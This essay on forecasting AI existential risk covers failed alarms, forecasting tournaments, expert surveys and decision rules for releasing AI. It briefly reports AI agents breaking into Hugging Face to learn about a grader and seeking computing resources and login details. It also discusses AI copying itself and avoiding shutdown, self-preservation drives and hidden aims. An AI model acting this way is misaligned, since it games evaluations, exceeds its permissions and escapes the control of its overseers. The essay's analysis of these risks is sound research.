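Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus, told a British scientific meeting in September 1933 that anyone who hoped to get power from transforming atoms was "talking moonshine". The physicist Leo Szilard read about the speech in *The Times* and was annoyed enough to look for a way to do it. Within weeks he thought of a nuclear chain reaction, in which each split atom releases particles that split others. Enrico Fermi's team produced one in Chicago in December 1942, and the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in August 1945, less than twelve years after the speech.

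Rutherford was right about the methods he knew. Firing particles at atoms used far more energy than it released, because so few of the particles hit a nucleus. He was wrong to extend that conclusion to methods nobody had yet thought of.

Alexander accuses Pinker of a similar mistake about language models. He says Pinker began doubting in 2019, around the time of GPT-2, that AI would become more intelligent. In 2022 the two men took part in a debate about whether larger models would overcome the failings of smaller ones. For example, GPT-3 could not reliably work out how many trophies are on a table if someone puts down two and then adds another. Alexander predicted that later models would stop making such mistakes, and Pinker guessed that they wouldn't. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who was on Alexander's side, recalls in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (2022) that Pinker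 was among those more impressed by GPT-3's blunders than by its abilities.

In 2023 Pinker noted that models could not infer that someone who was alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon. He added, "I doubt it will improve exponentially." GPT-4 could add two and one. Alexander reports that an OpenAI model slightly beyond GPT-6 has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. Improvement has been exponential on at least one measure. In April 2026 Kokotajlo estimated that the length of the programming tasks AI can complete was doubling every four months, or growing eightfold each year.

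In the same interview, Harvard Gazette's *Will ChatGPT supplant us as writers, thinkers?* (2023), Pinker also called ChatGPT impressive and expected it to be more so once it "stops making stuff up". He could answer Alexander from his broader position. *Steven Pinker on ChatGPT and AGI* (2023) quotes him as saying that we have, and probably always will have, devices that beat humans at some challenges and not at others. On this view, being better than GPT-3 at many tasks doesn't put GPT-6 on a path to being better at everything.

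This answer defends Pinker's theory of intelligence but not his forecasts. A theory that fits both GPT-3 and GPT-6 doesn't help much to predict what the next model will be unable to do. An AI also doesn't have to be better than people at everything to be dangerous. Still, Pinker's doubts were about what AI could do, and he could have been wrong about that but right that it won't try to kill us.

### Two calculations about nuclear explosions

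Rutherford and Pinker gave general judgements, but careful calculations can be wrong too. On March 1, 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers had predicted an explosion of about 6 megatons, equal to six million tons of TNT, but it measured 15 megatons.

The bomb's fuel contained two forms of lithium. The designers expected the lithium-6 to break down into tritium, which feeds the explosion, and the more plentiful lithium-7 to do almost nothing. But fast neutrons also broke up the lithium-7, producing much more tritium. Radioactive fallout reached inhabited islands and the 23 crew members of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died that September.

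The wartime physicists who calculated that a nuclear explosion would not set fire to the atmosphere were right. One difference from Castle Bravo is that they used deliberately pessimistic assumptions, which gave them a margin for error, while Castle Bravo's designers made a best guess. But cautious assumptions help only with the processes that someone has thought to include. If air had been capable of an unexpected reaction, like the one in lithium-7 that Castle Bravo's designers overlooked, the wartime calculation might have missed it. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller, who wrote up the argument in 1946, called further work "highly desirable" because the reasoning was complicated and the experimental evidence was poor.

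Physicists therefore got one of these two calculations right and the other wrong, which shows that excellent scientists can overlook something important in a high-stakes calculation. The philosopher Toby Ord, who compares the two in *The Precipice* (2020), cautions that this record doesn't mean the risk of igniting the atmosphere was 50%.

Ord had worked out what follows from this with Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). They were writing about the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that some people feared might create a black hole and destroy the Earth. Suppose that an argument A concludes that a disaster X is very unlikely. The real chance of X has two parts, one for the case where the argument is sound and one for the case where it isn't:

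P(X) = P(X | A is sound) × P(A is sound) + P(X | A is flawed) × P(A is flawed).

Say that a calculation puts the risk of disaster at one in a billion. There is a one-in-1,000 chance of a serious flaw in the theory, the model or the arithmetic, and if there is a flaw, the risk is one in 1,000. The total is then

0.999 × 0.000000001 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001,

or one in a million. This is a thousand times the calculated risk, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. A more precise calculation that gave one in a trillion would leave the total almost unchanged.

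A second argument helps much more. If it is independent of the first and equally reliable, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million, and the total falls to about two in a billion. The collider's defenders had several arguments, including that cosmic rays have been hitting the Earth for billions of years with more energy than the collider can produce. But the calculation only works if the arguments don't share a hidden assumption. If two teams had both ignored lithium-7, for example, their results would have agreed and both been wrong.

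The total risk also depends on how likely the disaster is if the argument is flawed. If other evidence makes it very unlikely even then, the total stays low. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg show that a tiny risk estimate needs support beyond the calculation that produced it, not that the disaster is likely.

The same reasoning limits confident predictions of doom. Suppose someone thinks AI has a 99% chance of killing everyone if a certain argument is sound, and a 5% chance otherwise. If there is a 20% chance that the argument is flawed, the overall estimate should be about 80%. Yudkowsky's near-certainty therefore requires him to be almost sure he has made no important mistake, and his track record is relevant to whether he should be.

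### Alarms that people acted on

Many programmers in the twentieth century saved memory by storing only the last two digits of the year, so their programs might treat 2000 as 1900. Experts warned of failures in banks, hospitals and power stations. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on corrections, and January 1, 2000, passed with few serious problems. Either the corrections prevented a disaster or none would have happened without them.

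Countries that did much less than the United States to fix the Year 2000 bug, such as Italy and Russia, also had few problems, which suggests that some of the money spent on repairs was wasted. But those countries relied less on computers, and they could use software that manufacturers had already corrected for other customers. The bug also caused some harm where it wasn't fixed. An uncorrected program in Sheffield, England, miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave 154 of them wrong estimates of their chance of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

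The ozone warning is a clearer case. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons, gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, would destroy part of the ozone layer that protects life from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a large hole over Antarctica in 1985, and governments agreed two years later to cut production of the gases. The layer is slowly recovering. A NASA-led team later simulated a world without the agreement, in which two-thirds of the ozone was gone by 2065.

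If we judged the warnings about the year 2000 bug and ozone only by whether disaster came, both would count as failures. To judge them properly, we need to know what would have happened if everyone had ignored them. For the year 2000 bug, countries that prepared less give a rough idea. For ozone, scientists have a tested theory and had already measured a hole. We would have no comparable evidence for AI, because a catastrophe that people had prevented would leave the same record as one that was never going to happen.

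This complicates some of Mueller's examples too. He quotes with approval a *New York Times* editorial arguing that people can restrain a dangerous innovation once they decide to. That is a hopeful lesson from the nuclear age, but fear of nuclear war was one reason for the restraint. Morgenthau was wrong that nothing could be done, but he may have helped persuade people to act.

### What failed alarms tell us about AI

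In *Desperately Trying to Fathom the Coffeepocalypse Argument* (2024), Alexander discusses critics who cite an old panic, such as the fear that coffee would ruin society, and conclude that the fear of AI is mistaken too. He objects that people have also worried about things that did happen, and asks why AI should be more like coffee than like those. One false alarm shows that people can worry needlessly, which nobody disputes. To show that they usually do, the critics would need to look at worries in general, not only false alarms.

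The best reply is that the argument is about how much we can learn from an alarm, not about AI itself. Most people can't check the technical case for AI risk, and know mainly that many intelligent people are frightened. If intelligent people were just as frightened of famine in 1968 and nuclear war in 1979, today's fear is weaker evidence than it seems. Alexander's objection doesn't defeat this reply, but the reply only removes a reason to believe AI is dangerous, without giving a reason to believe it is safe.

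Even a poor record doesn't make alarms worthless. Imagine 1,000 new technologies, of which ten would cause a catastrophe:

| | Experts raise an alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would cause a catastrophe | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Would not cause one | 90 | 900 | 990 |

Here 90 of the 99 alarms (91%) are false, so a critic could compile a long list of them. But a technology that sets off an alarm has a 9% chance of being catastrophic, compared with 1% for the average technology and about 0.1% for one that doesn't.

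If experts had instead raised alarms about 900 of the 990 harmless technologies, we would learn almost nothing from an alarm, since 9 out of 909 is again about 1%. The value of an alarm therefore depends heavily on how many harmless technologies nobody feared, and catalogues of failed predictions leave those out. Serious experts have predicted that nuclear weapons, engineered diseases, AI and a few other technologies would kill everyone, but they did not predict this about contact lenses or dishwashers. Critics who believe that experts predict doom about almost anything would have to count the technologies that nobody feared to show it.

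The reasons past alarms proved wrong also matter. Ehrlich was wrong largely because farmers were already planting wheat and rice with much higher yields. The nuclear powers avoided war partly because each side expected to be destroyed in return. If these factors prevented disaster, anyone who applies the record to AI should say what would prevent disaster from AI. An optimist could suggest that companies lose money when their products go wrong, or that small accidents will give enough warning. But these are arguments about AI, and their strength doesn't depend on the record of past alarms.

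No catalogue can include a correct prediction of human extinction, but someone could compile an impressive list of correct warnings about smaller disasters. Richard Clarke and R. P. Eddy's *Warnings* (2017) describes experts who foresaw events such as Hurricane Katrina, the Fukushima nuclear accident and the 2008 financial crisis, but were ignored by the authorities. Clarke and Eddy then ask whose warnings might be being ignored today, and Yudkowsky is one of their candidates. Neither their list of correct warnings nor Mueller's list of false alarms gives a success rate.

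People also remember failed reassurances more than correct ones. Rutherford's remark is famous because it was so wrong, while few people remember the thousands of engineers who correctly said that a bridge would stand or a test would be harmless.

### A fair count

A fair count would begin with a rule for which predictions to include, written by someone who doesn't know how they turned out. The rule might be to include every forecast of mass death that appeared in a few leading newspapers and scientific journals between 1900 and 2000, and every assurance in the same publications that a feared disaster would not happen. The count would also need to include disasters nobody predicted and innovations nobody feared.

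For each prediction, the researchers would then record the date by which it should have come true, its probability and any conditions. They would have to put predictions like Thunberg's and Carter's in a separate group, along with warnings that people acted on. It would also help to record how bad the outcome was, because a forecast of a billion deaths followed by a million is wrong in a different way from one followed by none.

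The probabilities people gave are particularly important in judging past alarms. Mueller jokes that if we are still here in ten years, people who gave a 10% chance of extinction can say they were 90% right. He is correct that one such forecast is nearly impossible to refute. But if 29 independent forecasts of 10% were accurate, the chance that none came true would be less than 5%. Twenty-nine failed alarms from people who were certain would not test such forecasts, because they would show only that those people were too confident.

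Some forecasts about AI already meet most of these conditions, since they have a date and a reasonably clear outcome and were on record before anyone knew the answer. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, quotes Buck Shlegeris as giving perhaps a 20% chance that misaligned AI will make normal life impossible by November 2027, by killing or enslaving people or through collateral damage such as a war. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% covers the period until 2036. Marcus, by contrast, has said that AI will not kill all humans by 2030.

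Forecasts about AI are correlated. If AI progress stalls next year, almost every current alarm about AI will prove wrong for the same reason, and if an AI system kills a great many people, so will almost every reassurance. A hundred forecasts about AI may therefore be little more evidence of forecasters' accuracy than one, and a fair test of forecasters would also need their forecasts about other things.

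## What have forecasting studies found about the disagreement?

Since 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, has collected dated forecasts about AI from people who worry about it and people who mostly don't. Enough of these forecasts can now be checked to show that both AI experts and skilled general forecasters underestimated AI's progress, and that the general forecasters underestimated it more. We have learned far less about the risk of extinction. People whose estimates of that risk differ widely often expect similar things from the next few years, and long discussions between them have changed few minds.

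### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, 169 people took part in the institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were *superforecasters*, people with a record of accurate short-term forecasts in tournaments, and the others were experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. Over four stages, they made forecasts, explained them in writing and revised them after discussion in teams.

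The organizers could reward accuracy on questions that would have an answer by 2030. For questions about later dates, they also asked participants to predict what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and rewarded those who came closest. Bonuses for persuasive explanations gave everyone a reason to share their best arguments.

The table shows the median estimates for 2100. A catastrophe here means the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years. The figures for all causes come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023), and those for AI come from *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues.

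| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Catastrophe from AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% |

The experts' figure for extinction from AI is about eight times the superforecasters' figure. The two groups were closest on nuclear war.

Neither group materially changed the other's views. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find this puzzling if the participants were carefully weighing evidence, but less so if they were looking for support for their existing beliefs. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future, where nobody would soon prove them wrong, but not about the near future. They also overestimated how worried other participants were. The difference between their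 near-term and long-term forecasts has a more charitable explanation, since someone who thinks AI becomes dangerous only above a level of ability it has not yet reached will also make ordinary forecasts for the next few years and alarming ones for later.

Participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of every risk. This is weak evidence for the low estimates, because superforecasters' advantage at this task came from knowing what other superforecasters thought.

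The participants were not randomly sampled, and experts who volunteer for months of debate about human extinction probably take the subject more seriously than their colleagues do. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. According to a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

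The form of a question can also affect the answer. In a separate survey, members of the public gave extinction risks about a million times lower when they answered in odds, such as one in 1,000, than in percentages. An employee of the institute thought the tournament's participants were less easily swayed, because most experts had considered the risks before and superforecasters are used to probabilities. This is plausible, but it was a personal judgement rather than a measurement. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, said in an interview that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains" (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*). The difference between 0.38% and 3% may therefore be more informative than either number.

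### The forecasts that have come due

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reported that superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate overall. The most and least accurate groups were 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could easily be due to chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than educated members of the public.

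However, individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting that nothing will change and the other that the current trend will continue. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or about things that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the medians still did not outperform the trend rule.

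AI progress surprised both groups. The table shows the probability each group had given to the results AI achieved on three standard tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
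| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The superforecasters had expected an AI to win Olympiad gold in 2035, and the experts in 2030.

Some teams in the tournament had argued for slow progress because AI had previously taken longer than predicted. Their reference class was past predictions about AI, and it misled them. They could instead have extended the recent trend in test scores. The trend rule's success suggests that extending trends often works well, although its score covers all 38 questions, not just those about AI.

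Both groups expected too much progress in climate technology, but the superforecasters were more cautious and came closer. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The results therefore count against expecting little change in AI, but not in every field.

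On each of the four AI questions, the experts gave the true outcome between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. This is a reason to trust the experts more about AI progress, but the four results are not independent, since the same advances in language models helped with all of them. Multiplying the four ratios together, which would favour the experts by about 65 to 1, therefore overstates the evidence. If we count the four results as a single surprise, they favour the experts by only about 2.5 to 1.

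The lesson for extinction is even weaker, because faster progress raises the risk only to the extent that powerful AI is dangerous. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225%, and experts put it at 2%. When both groups assumed that AI able to replace human labour would arrive by 2070, the superforecasters' figure rose to 1% and the experts' to 6%. Most of the disagreement would therefore probably have remained even if the superforecasters had been right about the pace of AI.

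The Forecasting Research Institute also checked whether participants' accuracy on the 38 questions correlated with their views about the long-term risks, and found that all the correlations were close to zero. Accuracy on topics such as hydrogen prices may have little to do with judgement about AI, but these results give no reason to prefer the estimates of either the worried or the unworried participants.

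### Looking for questions that would change minds

Some critics of the tournament suspected that the participants had not spent enough time on one another's arguments. In April and May 2023 the institute ran another study, with 22 people. Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1%, and 11 concerned participants whom they expected to put the chance of existential catastrophe above 10%. They began the search for concerned participants with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study. Because the groups were chosen for their opposing views, the gap between them does not show how widely informed people disagree.

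In this study, an existential catastrophe meant either extinction or a collapse of the population or economy lasting at least a million years. A future in which billions of people live permanently under AI control would not count as one.

The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. They read background material, argued online and held video calls in which they had to summarize each other's views. They learned to do this well, but their estimates hardly changed. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates. Three of them attributed this to how governments and the public had responded to AI that spring, and another cited a better understanding of the base rate at which other species died out after humans arose.

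The participants also searched for *cruxes*, questions whose answers would change their minds, and concentrated on those that would have an answer by 2030. A good crux must have an uncertain answer as well as an important one. Suppose that someone puts the risk of catastrophe at 25% and thinks a certain piece of good news has a 20% chance of arriving. If it arrives, the estimate will fall to 6.2%, and if not, it will rise to 29.7%. The two possible estimates must average out to the present one:

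0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%.

The answer is useful because the person expects it to change their estimate, though they can't say in advance whether the estimate will go up or down. About half of the concerned participants had a crux at least as informative as this one.

A question that helps one person may not bring two people closer together. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore also calculated how far apart each possible pair of opponents would expect to be once they knew the answer. The participants and organizers proposed about 250 ideas for questions, and the participants made quick forecasts on 33 of them and more careful ones on four.

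The question that did most to bring the groups together was whether METR or a similar organization would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI models can do three things: copy themselves without human help, acquire resources, and avoid being shut down in the real world. One pair of participants began 22.7 percentage points apart:

| | Sceptic's estimate | Concerned participant's estimate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
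| Before the answer | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| If the answer is yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | About 30 points |
| If the answer is no | 0.196% | 19.4% | About 19 points |

The sceptic gave "yes" a 15% chance and the concerned participant 31.5%. If the two outcomes are weighted using a probability between these, the expected gap shrinks by only about one percentage point, or roughly 5%. The groups would converge mainly if nothing alarming happened.

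Measuring the gap in percentage points makes the sceptics look more stubborn than they were. The median sceptic gave "yes" only a 1% chance, but would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1% if the answer were "yes". By Bayes's theorem, this means treating a "yes" as about ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. The concerned participant in the table would treat it as only about one and a half times as likely. But the sceptics began so low that a tenfold increase would still leave them far below the other group.

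The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is relevant to this question because many of the agents sought computing resources and login details, but it doesn't answer the question, which requires all three abilities.

Each group's most informative question was whether people like its own members would change their minds. For the sceptics, it was whether the median superforecaster would come to put the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more. For the concerned group, it was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates. Such a change would not affect the median sceptic's estimate. A theoretical solution to alignment that most careful experts accepted would lower the median concerned estimate from 25% to 2%, and would also leave the median sceptic's unchanged. Sceptics were more interested in visible events, such as a developer shutting down an expensive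 AI system because it had sought power.

The groups therefore disagreed about the burden of proof. The sceptics wanted the danger demonstrated before they raised their low estimates, while the concerned participants started with high estimates and would lower them if the danger did not appear.

### How fast does the world change?

Both groups expected AI to surpass people at more than 95% of economically important mental tasks by 2100. The sceptics gave this a 90% chance and the concerned group 88%. They disagreed about whether and when AI would displace humans as the main force that shapes the future. The concerned group's median date was 2045. The sceptics' was 2450, and three of the 11 sceptics said it would never happen.

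Rosenberg and colleagues also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes from AI, which included extinction, the loss of half the world's population and a severe fall in human well-being. The median estimates for each period were:

| Period | Sceptics | Concerned participants |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |

For the whole thousand years, the sceptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. (Each figure is a separate median, so the columns don't add up to these totals.) The two medians are surprisingly close, but this is partly because the wider definition groups together different predictions, such as a sceptic's that AI will make people miserable in 2300 and a pessimist's that it will kill everyone in 2040.

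The sceptics expected slow change because they thought that some important tasks would still need people, as has happened with self-driving cars, that robots would improve more slowly than software, and that companies would need time to adopt the new systems. Some cited the planning fallacy, since new technology usually takes longer than its developers expect. One doubted that an AI could kill everyone without enormous advances in robotics, because machines are hard to keep running.

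These arguments relied on the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, which makes a sudden extinction unlikely. The concerned participants started instead from the large mammals that died out after humans arrived, one of the precedents that Freitas-Groff used. The 22 participants had weeks to talk but could not agree on which starting point was better.

Both groups in the study began with past cases, so the results do not fit a simple division between optimists who count past cases and pessimists who imagine attacks. The concerned participants gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several logical steps, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments help predict the future.

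The sceptics still had some concern about AI risk. One said that a 1% risk is high, and another said that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity calls for the same policies as a 25% chance.

### Surveys in 2025 and 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the results of the ninth survey, which ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026. Respondents estimated the chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median estimate was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. Superforecasters can therefore expect serious accidents from AI even if they doubt that it will cause human extinction.

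The survey also asked how the risk of a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity depends on how fast AI advances. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks. The median expert's estimates of a catastrophe caused by AI were:

| Date | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
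| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Both optimists and pessimists said rapid progress leaves less time for governments and society to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller accidents would lead to protective measures before so many people died. The experts' estimates for 2050 and 2100 are five times as high if progress is rapid, so a forecaster who misjudges how fast AI will progress may also misjudge the danger. But even with rapid progress, the median expert thinks a catastrophe on this scale probably won't happen this century.

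The panel also shows how much the wording of a question can matter. Experts and superforecasters gave a 50% chance that the American, British or EU authorities would restrict an AI system's first public release on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models. The suspension did not count as restricting a first release, because Anthropic had already released both models.

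In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) used a survey of 111 AI experts to look for the beliefs behind such estimates. The answers formed two clusters. Experts in one saw AI as a tool that people control, and tended to agree that future AI will have no goals of its own, that we can always turn it off, and that people overstate the risk of catastrophe. Experts in the other saw future AI as an agent that may develop a drive to preserve itself. This split is close to the dispute over whether anything in AI development will search for ways around its makers' precautions.

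The least concerned experts also knew the least about AI safety research. Of all respondents, 63% had at most heard of *instrumental convergence*, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would seek many of the same means, such as resources and staying switched on. Field suggests that communication about AI safety should begin by explaining such concepts. However, people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it, so their concern may explain their knowledge. The sceptics in Rosenberg and colleagues' study learned the arguments thoroughly and still gave a median estimate of 0.12%. Field's results are also uncertain because only about 10% of the people he contacted replied, and fewer than a tenth of those who did were safety researchers.

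Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. When 1,321 AI researchers answered the same question in an earlier survey, their median was lower, at 5%, but their answers varied more, with the middle 90% ranging from 0% to 70%.

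The models' agreement is not strong evidence that the risk is 10%, because the 241 models may be far from independent. They learned from much of the same writing, which includes surveys of experts, and 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. More expensive models, which are usually more capable, gave higher estimates, with the typical figure rising from 7.0% for the cheapest to 13.2% for the most expensive. This could mean that more capable models estimate the risk more accurately, but Kauk did not test that, and companies train their expensive models differently in many ways. More reasoning hardly changed the models' best estimates.

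### What an answer in 2100 would tell us

Nobody has ever scored a forecast of human extinction, and even the outcome in 2100 may not settle who was right. The sceptics in Rosenberg and colleagues' study gave a 99.88% chance that the century would end without an existential catastrophe from AI, and the concerned participants gave 80%. If no catastrophe happens, someone who had trusted both figures equally should become only 56% confident in the sceptics' figure. A catastrophe might leave nobody to compare the forecasts, but it would favour the concerned participants' figure by more than 160 to 1.

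Forecasts for nearer dates can be useful, but we don't know how far skill at making them carries over to forecasts for the end of the century. Most research on forecasting covers questions that resolve within two years. Rosenberg and colleagues cite one study of forecasts over 25 years, in which experts beat simple base rates on some types of question but were much less accurate than they were over two years.

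The next large set of answers from the 2022 tournament is due in 2030. One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The question about AI models that can copy themselves and avoid shutdown is also due to be answered at the end of that year. If both answers are yes, many of the sceptics will have reason, by their own account, to raise their estimates, and if both are no, many of the concerned participants will have reason to lower theirs.

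## How can both ways of reasoning enter one decision?

Anyone deciding whether to release an AI system has to allow for accidents and for adversaries. A simple formula covers both. Let a be the chance of a catastrophe in ordinary use, q the chance that a capable adversary exists, and s the chance that its search succeeds. Then

total risk = (1 − q)a + qs.

If a is 0.0001 and s is 0.5, the two terms are equal when q is about 0.0002, or one in 5,000. At higher values of q, the adversary accounts for most of the risk. When q is 1%, the total risk is about 0.51%, and 98% of it comes from the adversary. Making the system ten times as reliable in ordinary use would then lower the total by less than 2%, while halving either q or s would nearly halve it.

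People who agree about the record can therefore disagree widely about the risk. With the same a, someone who puts q at 1% and s at 10% gets a total of 0.11%, while someone who puts both at 50% gets 25%. According to Lawfare's review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, their case depends on how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what happens before anyone builds a superhuman AI. The difficulty of alignment mostly determines q, the misaligned AI's chance of success is s, and events before a superhuman AI is built could change both.

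Past cases can help to estimate q and s as well as a, if they involve the same kind of adversary and the same harm. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to learn about a grader, which is evidence that AI systems will search for ways around restrictions, but much weaker evidence about how many systems would pursue a goal at the cost of human lives. Similarly, the 90% success rate of Nasr and colleagues' attacks on published defences is not an estimate of s for extinction. To cause extinction, an AI would have to escape its developers' control, gain enough resources and overcome people's efforts to stop it. Past break-ins are some evidence about the first step but very little about the other two.

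### Three decision rules

People who agree on q and s might still disagree about what to do. Suppose a company has a new AI system that could cause a $2,000 billion disaster. An adversary would succeed half the time, or one time in ten if the company spent $10 billion on safeguards. If the company didn't release the system, it would lose $100 billion in benefits. The company puts q at 1% and ignores ordinary accidents. The table gives the costs in billions of dollars.

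| Policy | Cost if there is no adversary | Average cost if there is one | Expected cost | Cost with 10% weight on the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release as it is | 0 | 1,000 | 10 | 109 |
| Release with safeguards | 10 | 210 | 12 | 32 |
| Do not release | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Each of three common rules recommends a different policy:

- **Expected value** chooses the lowest average cost, so the company releases the system as it is.
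- **Minimax** chooses the policy whose worst case is least bad, so the company does not release the system.
- **A mixture** gives the worst case a fixed weight, here 10%, and the expected cost the other 90%. The company releases the system with safeguards.

Under expected value, safeguards would also be the best choice if q were between 1.25% and 45%, and not releasing would be best if q were higher. Under minimax, not releasing would be best even if the chance of an adversary were one in a billion, because minimax doesn't use q. Under the mixture, safeguards are best for any weight between about 0.3% and 44%, so people can agree on safeguards without agreeing on the exact weight.

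In this example, giving the worst case a 10% weight has the same effect as raising q from 1% to 10.9%. This is useful protection for someone who suspects their estimate of q is too low. But it doesn't avoid the argument about probabilities, because anyone who thinks q is tiny will ask why the worst case deserves so much weight.

Minimax also depends on how the analyst describes the worst case. The table uses the average cost when there is an adversary. If the analyst used the cost of the disaster itself, releasing the system with safeguards would cost $2,010 billion and releasing it without them $2,000 billion, because the safeguards might fail and the company would still have paid for them. Under this version of the rule, releasing the system with a safeguard that can fail is always worse than releasing it without one.

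### Irreversible harm and the cost of caution

If people could never recover from the disaster, the company should assign it a higher cost. At ten times the original figure, the expected cost is $100 billion without safeguards and $30 billion with them, so releasing the system with safeguards has the highest expected value. At a hundred times the original figure, not releasing it has the highest expected value. A large enough loss can therefore justify great caution without a special rule for worst cases.

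If the loss is infinite, any probability of it above zero is enough to rule out release. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal punishment makes it rational to believe in God. The comparison applies to people who would act on any probability, but not to someone who thinks the risk is 5% and counts only the people alive today.

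Caution can also cause irreversible harm. In the version where the disaster costs a hundred times the original figure, if not releasing the system had a 0.1% chance of leading to something equally bad, such as a permanent dictatorship, the expected cost of not releasing it would rise by $200 billion to $300 billion. Releasing it with safeguards, at an expected cost of $210 billion, would then be the best choice again.

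Irreversible harm makes it more valuable to wait for information. Suppose a delay costs $10 billion and reveals for certain whether there is an adversary, and the company then releases the system only if there isn't one. The expected cost of this plan is $11 billion. With the original figures, that is slightly worse than releasing immediately. If the disaster costs ten times as much, waiting is much better than releasing with safeguards, which has an expected cost of $30 billion. LawAI, which studies law and policy on AI, argues that governments should keep their options open because AI may soon transform society and nobody knows what it will be able to do. But a delay helps only if people learn something from it, and an AI that hides its aims might look just as safe a year later.

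### What counts as a catastrophe?

These calculations need a measure of how bad each outcome is, and the worst possible outcome is a poor standard because a catastrophe can be much less bad than that. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) point out in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* that people who worry about misaligned AI mostly don't expect it to be malicious. They expect it to cause a catastrophe as a by-product of pursuing some other goal. Similarly, people who cut down a rainforest harm its animals, but much less than if they had set out to torture them.

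Marklund and his co-authors use two other reference points. The *baseline value* is how good the future would be, according to the designer's preferences, if nobody deployed the AI. The *orthogonal value* is how good it would be if the state of the world were unrelated to those preferences, as if everything had been arranged at random. It is usually far lower than the baseline because people have spent centuries improving their surroundings and have evolved to need conditions that Earth already has, such as oxygen in the air.

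An AI does harm if it leaves the world's value below the baseline. The harm becomes more catastrophic as the world's value falls toward the orthogonal value, meaning the AI has undone more of what makes the world good for people. A robot that knocks over a vase does very little harm on this scale.

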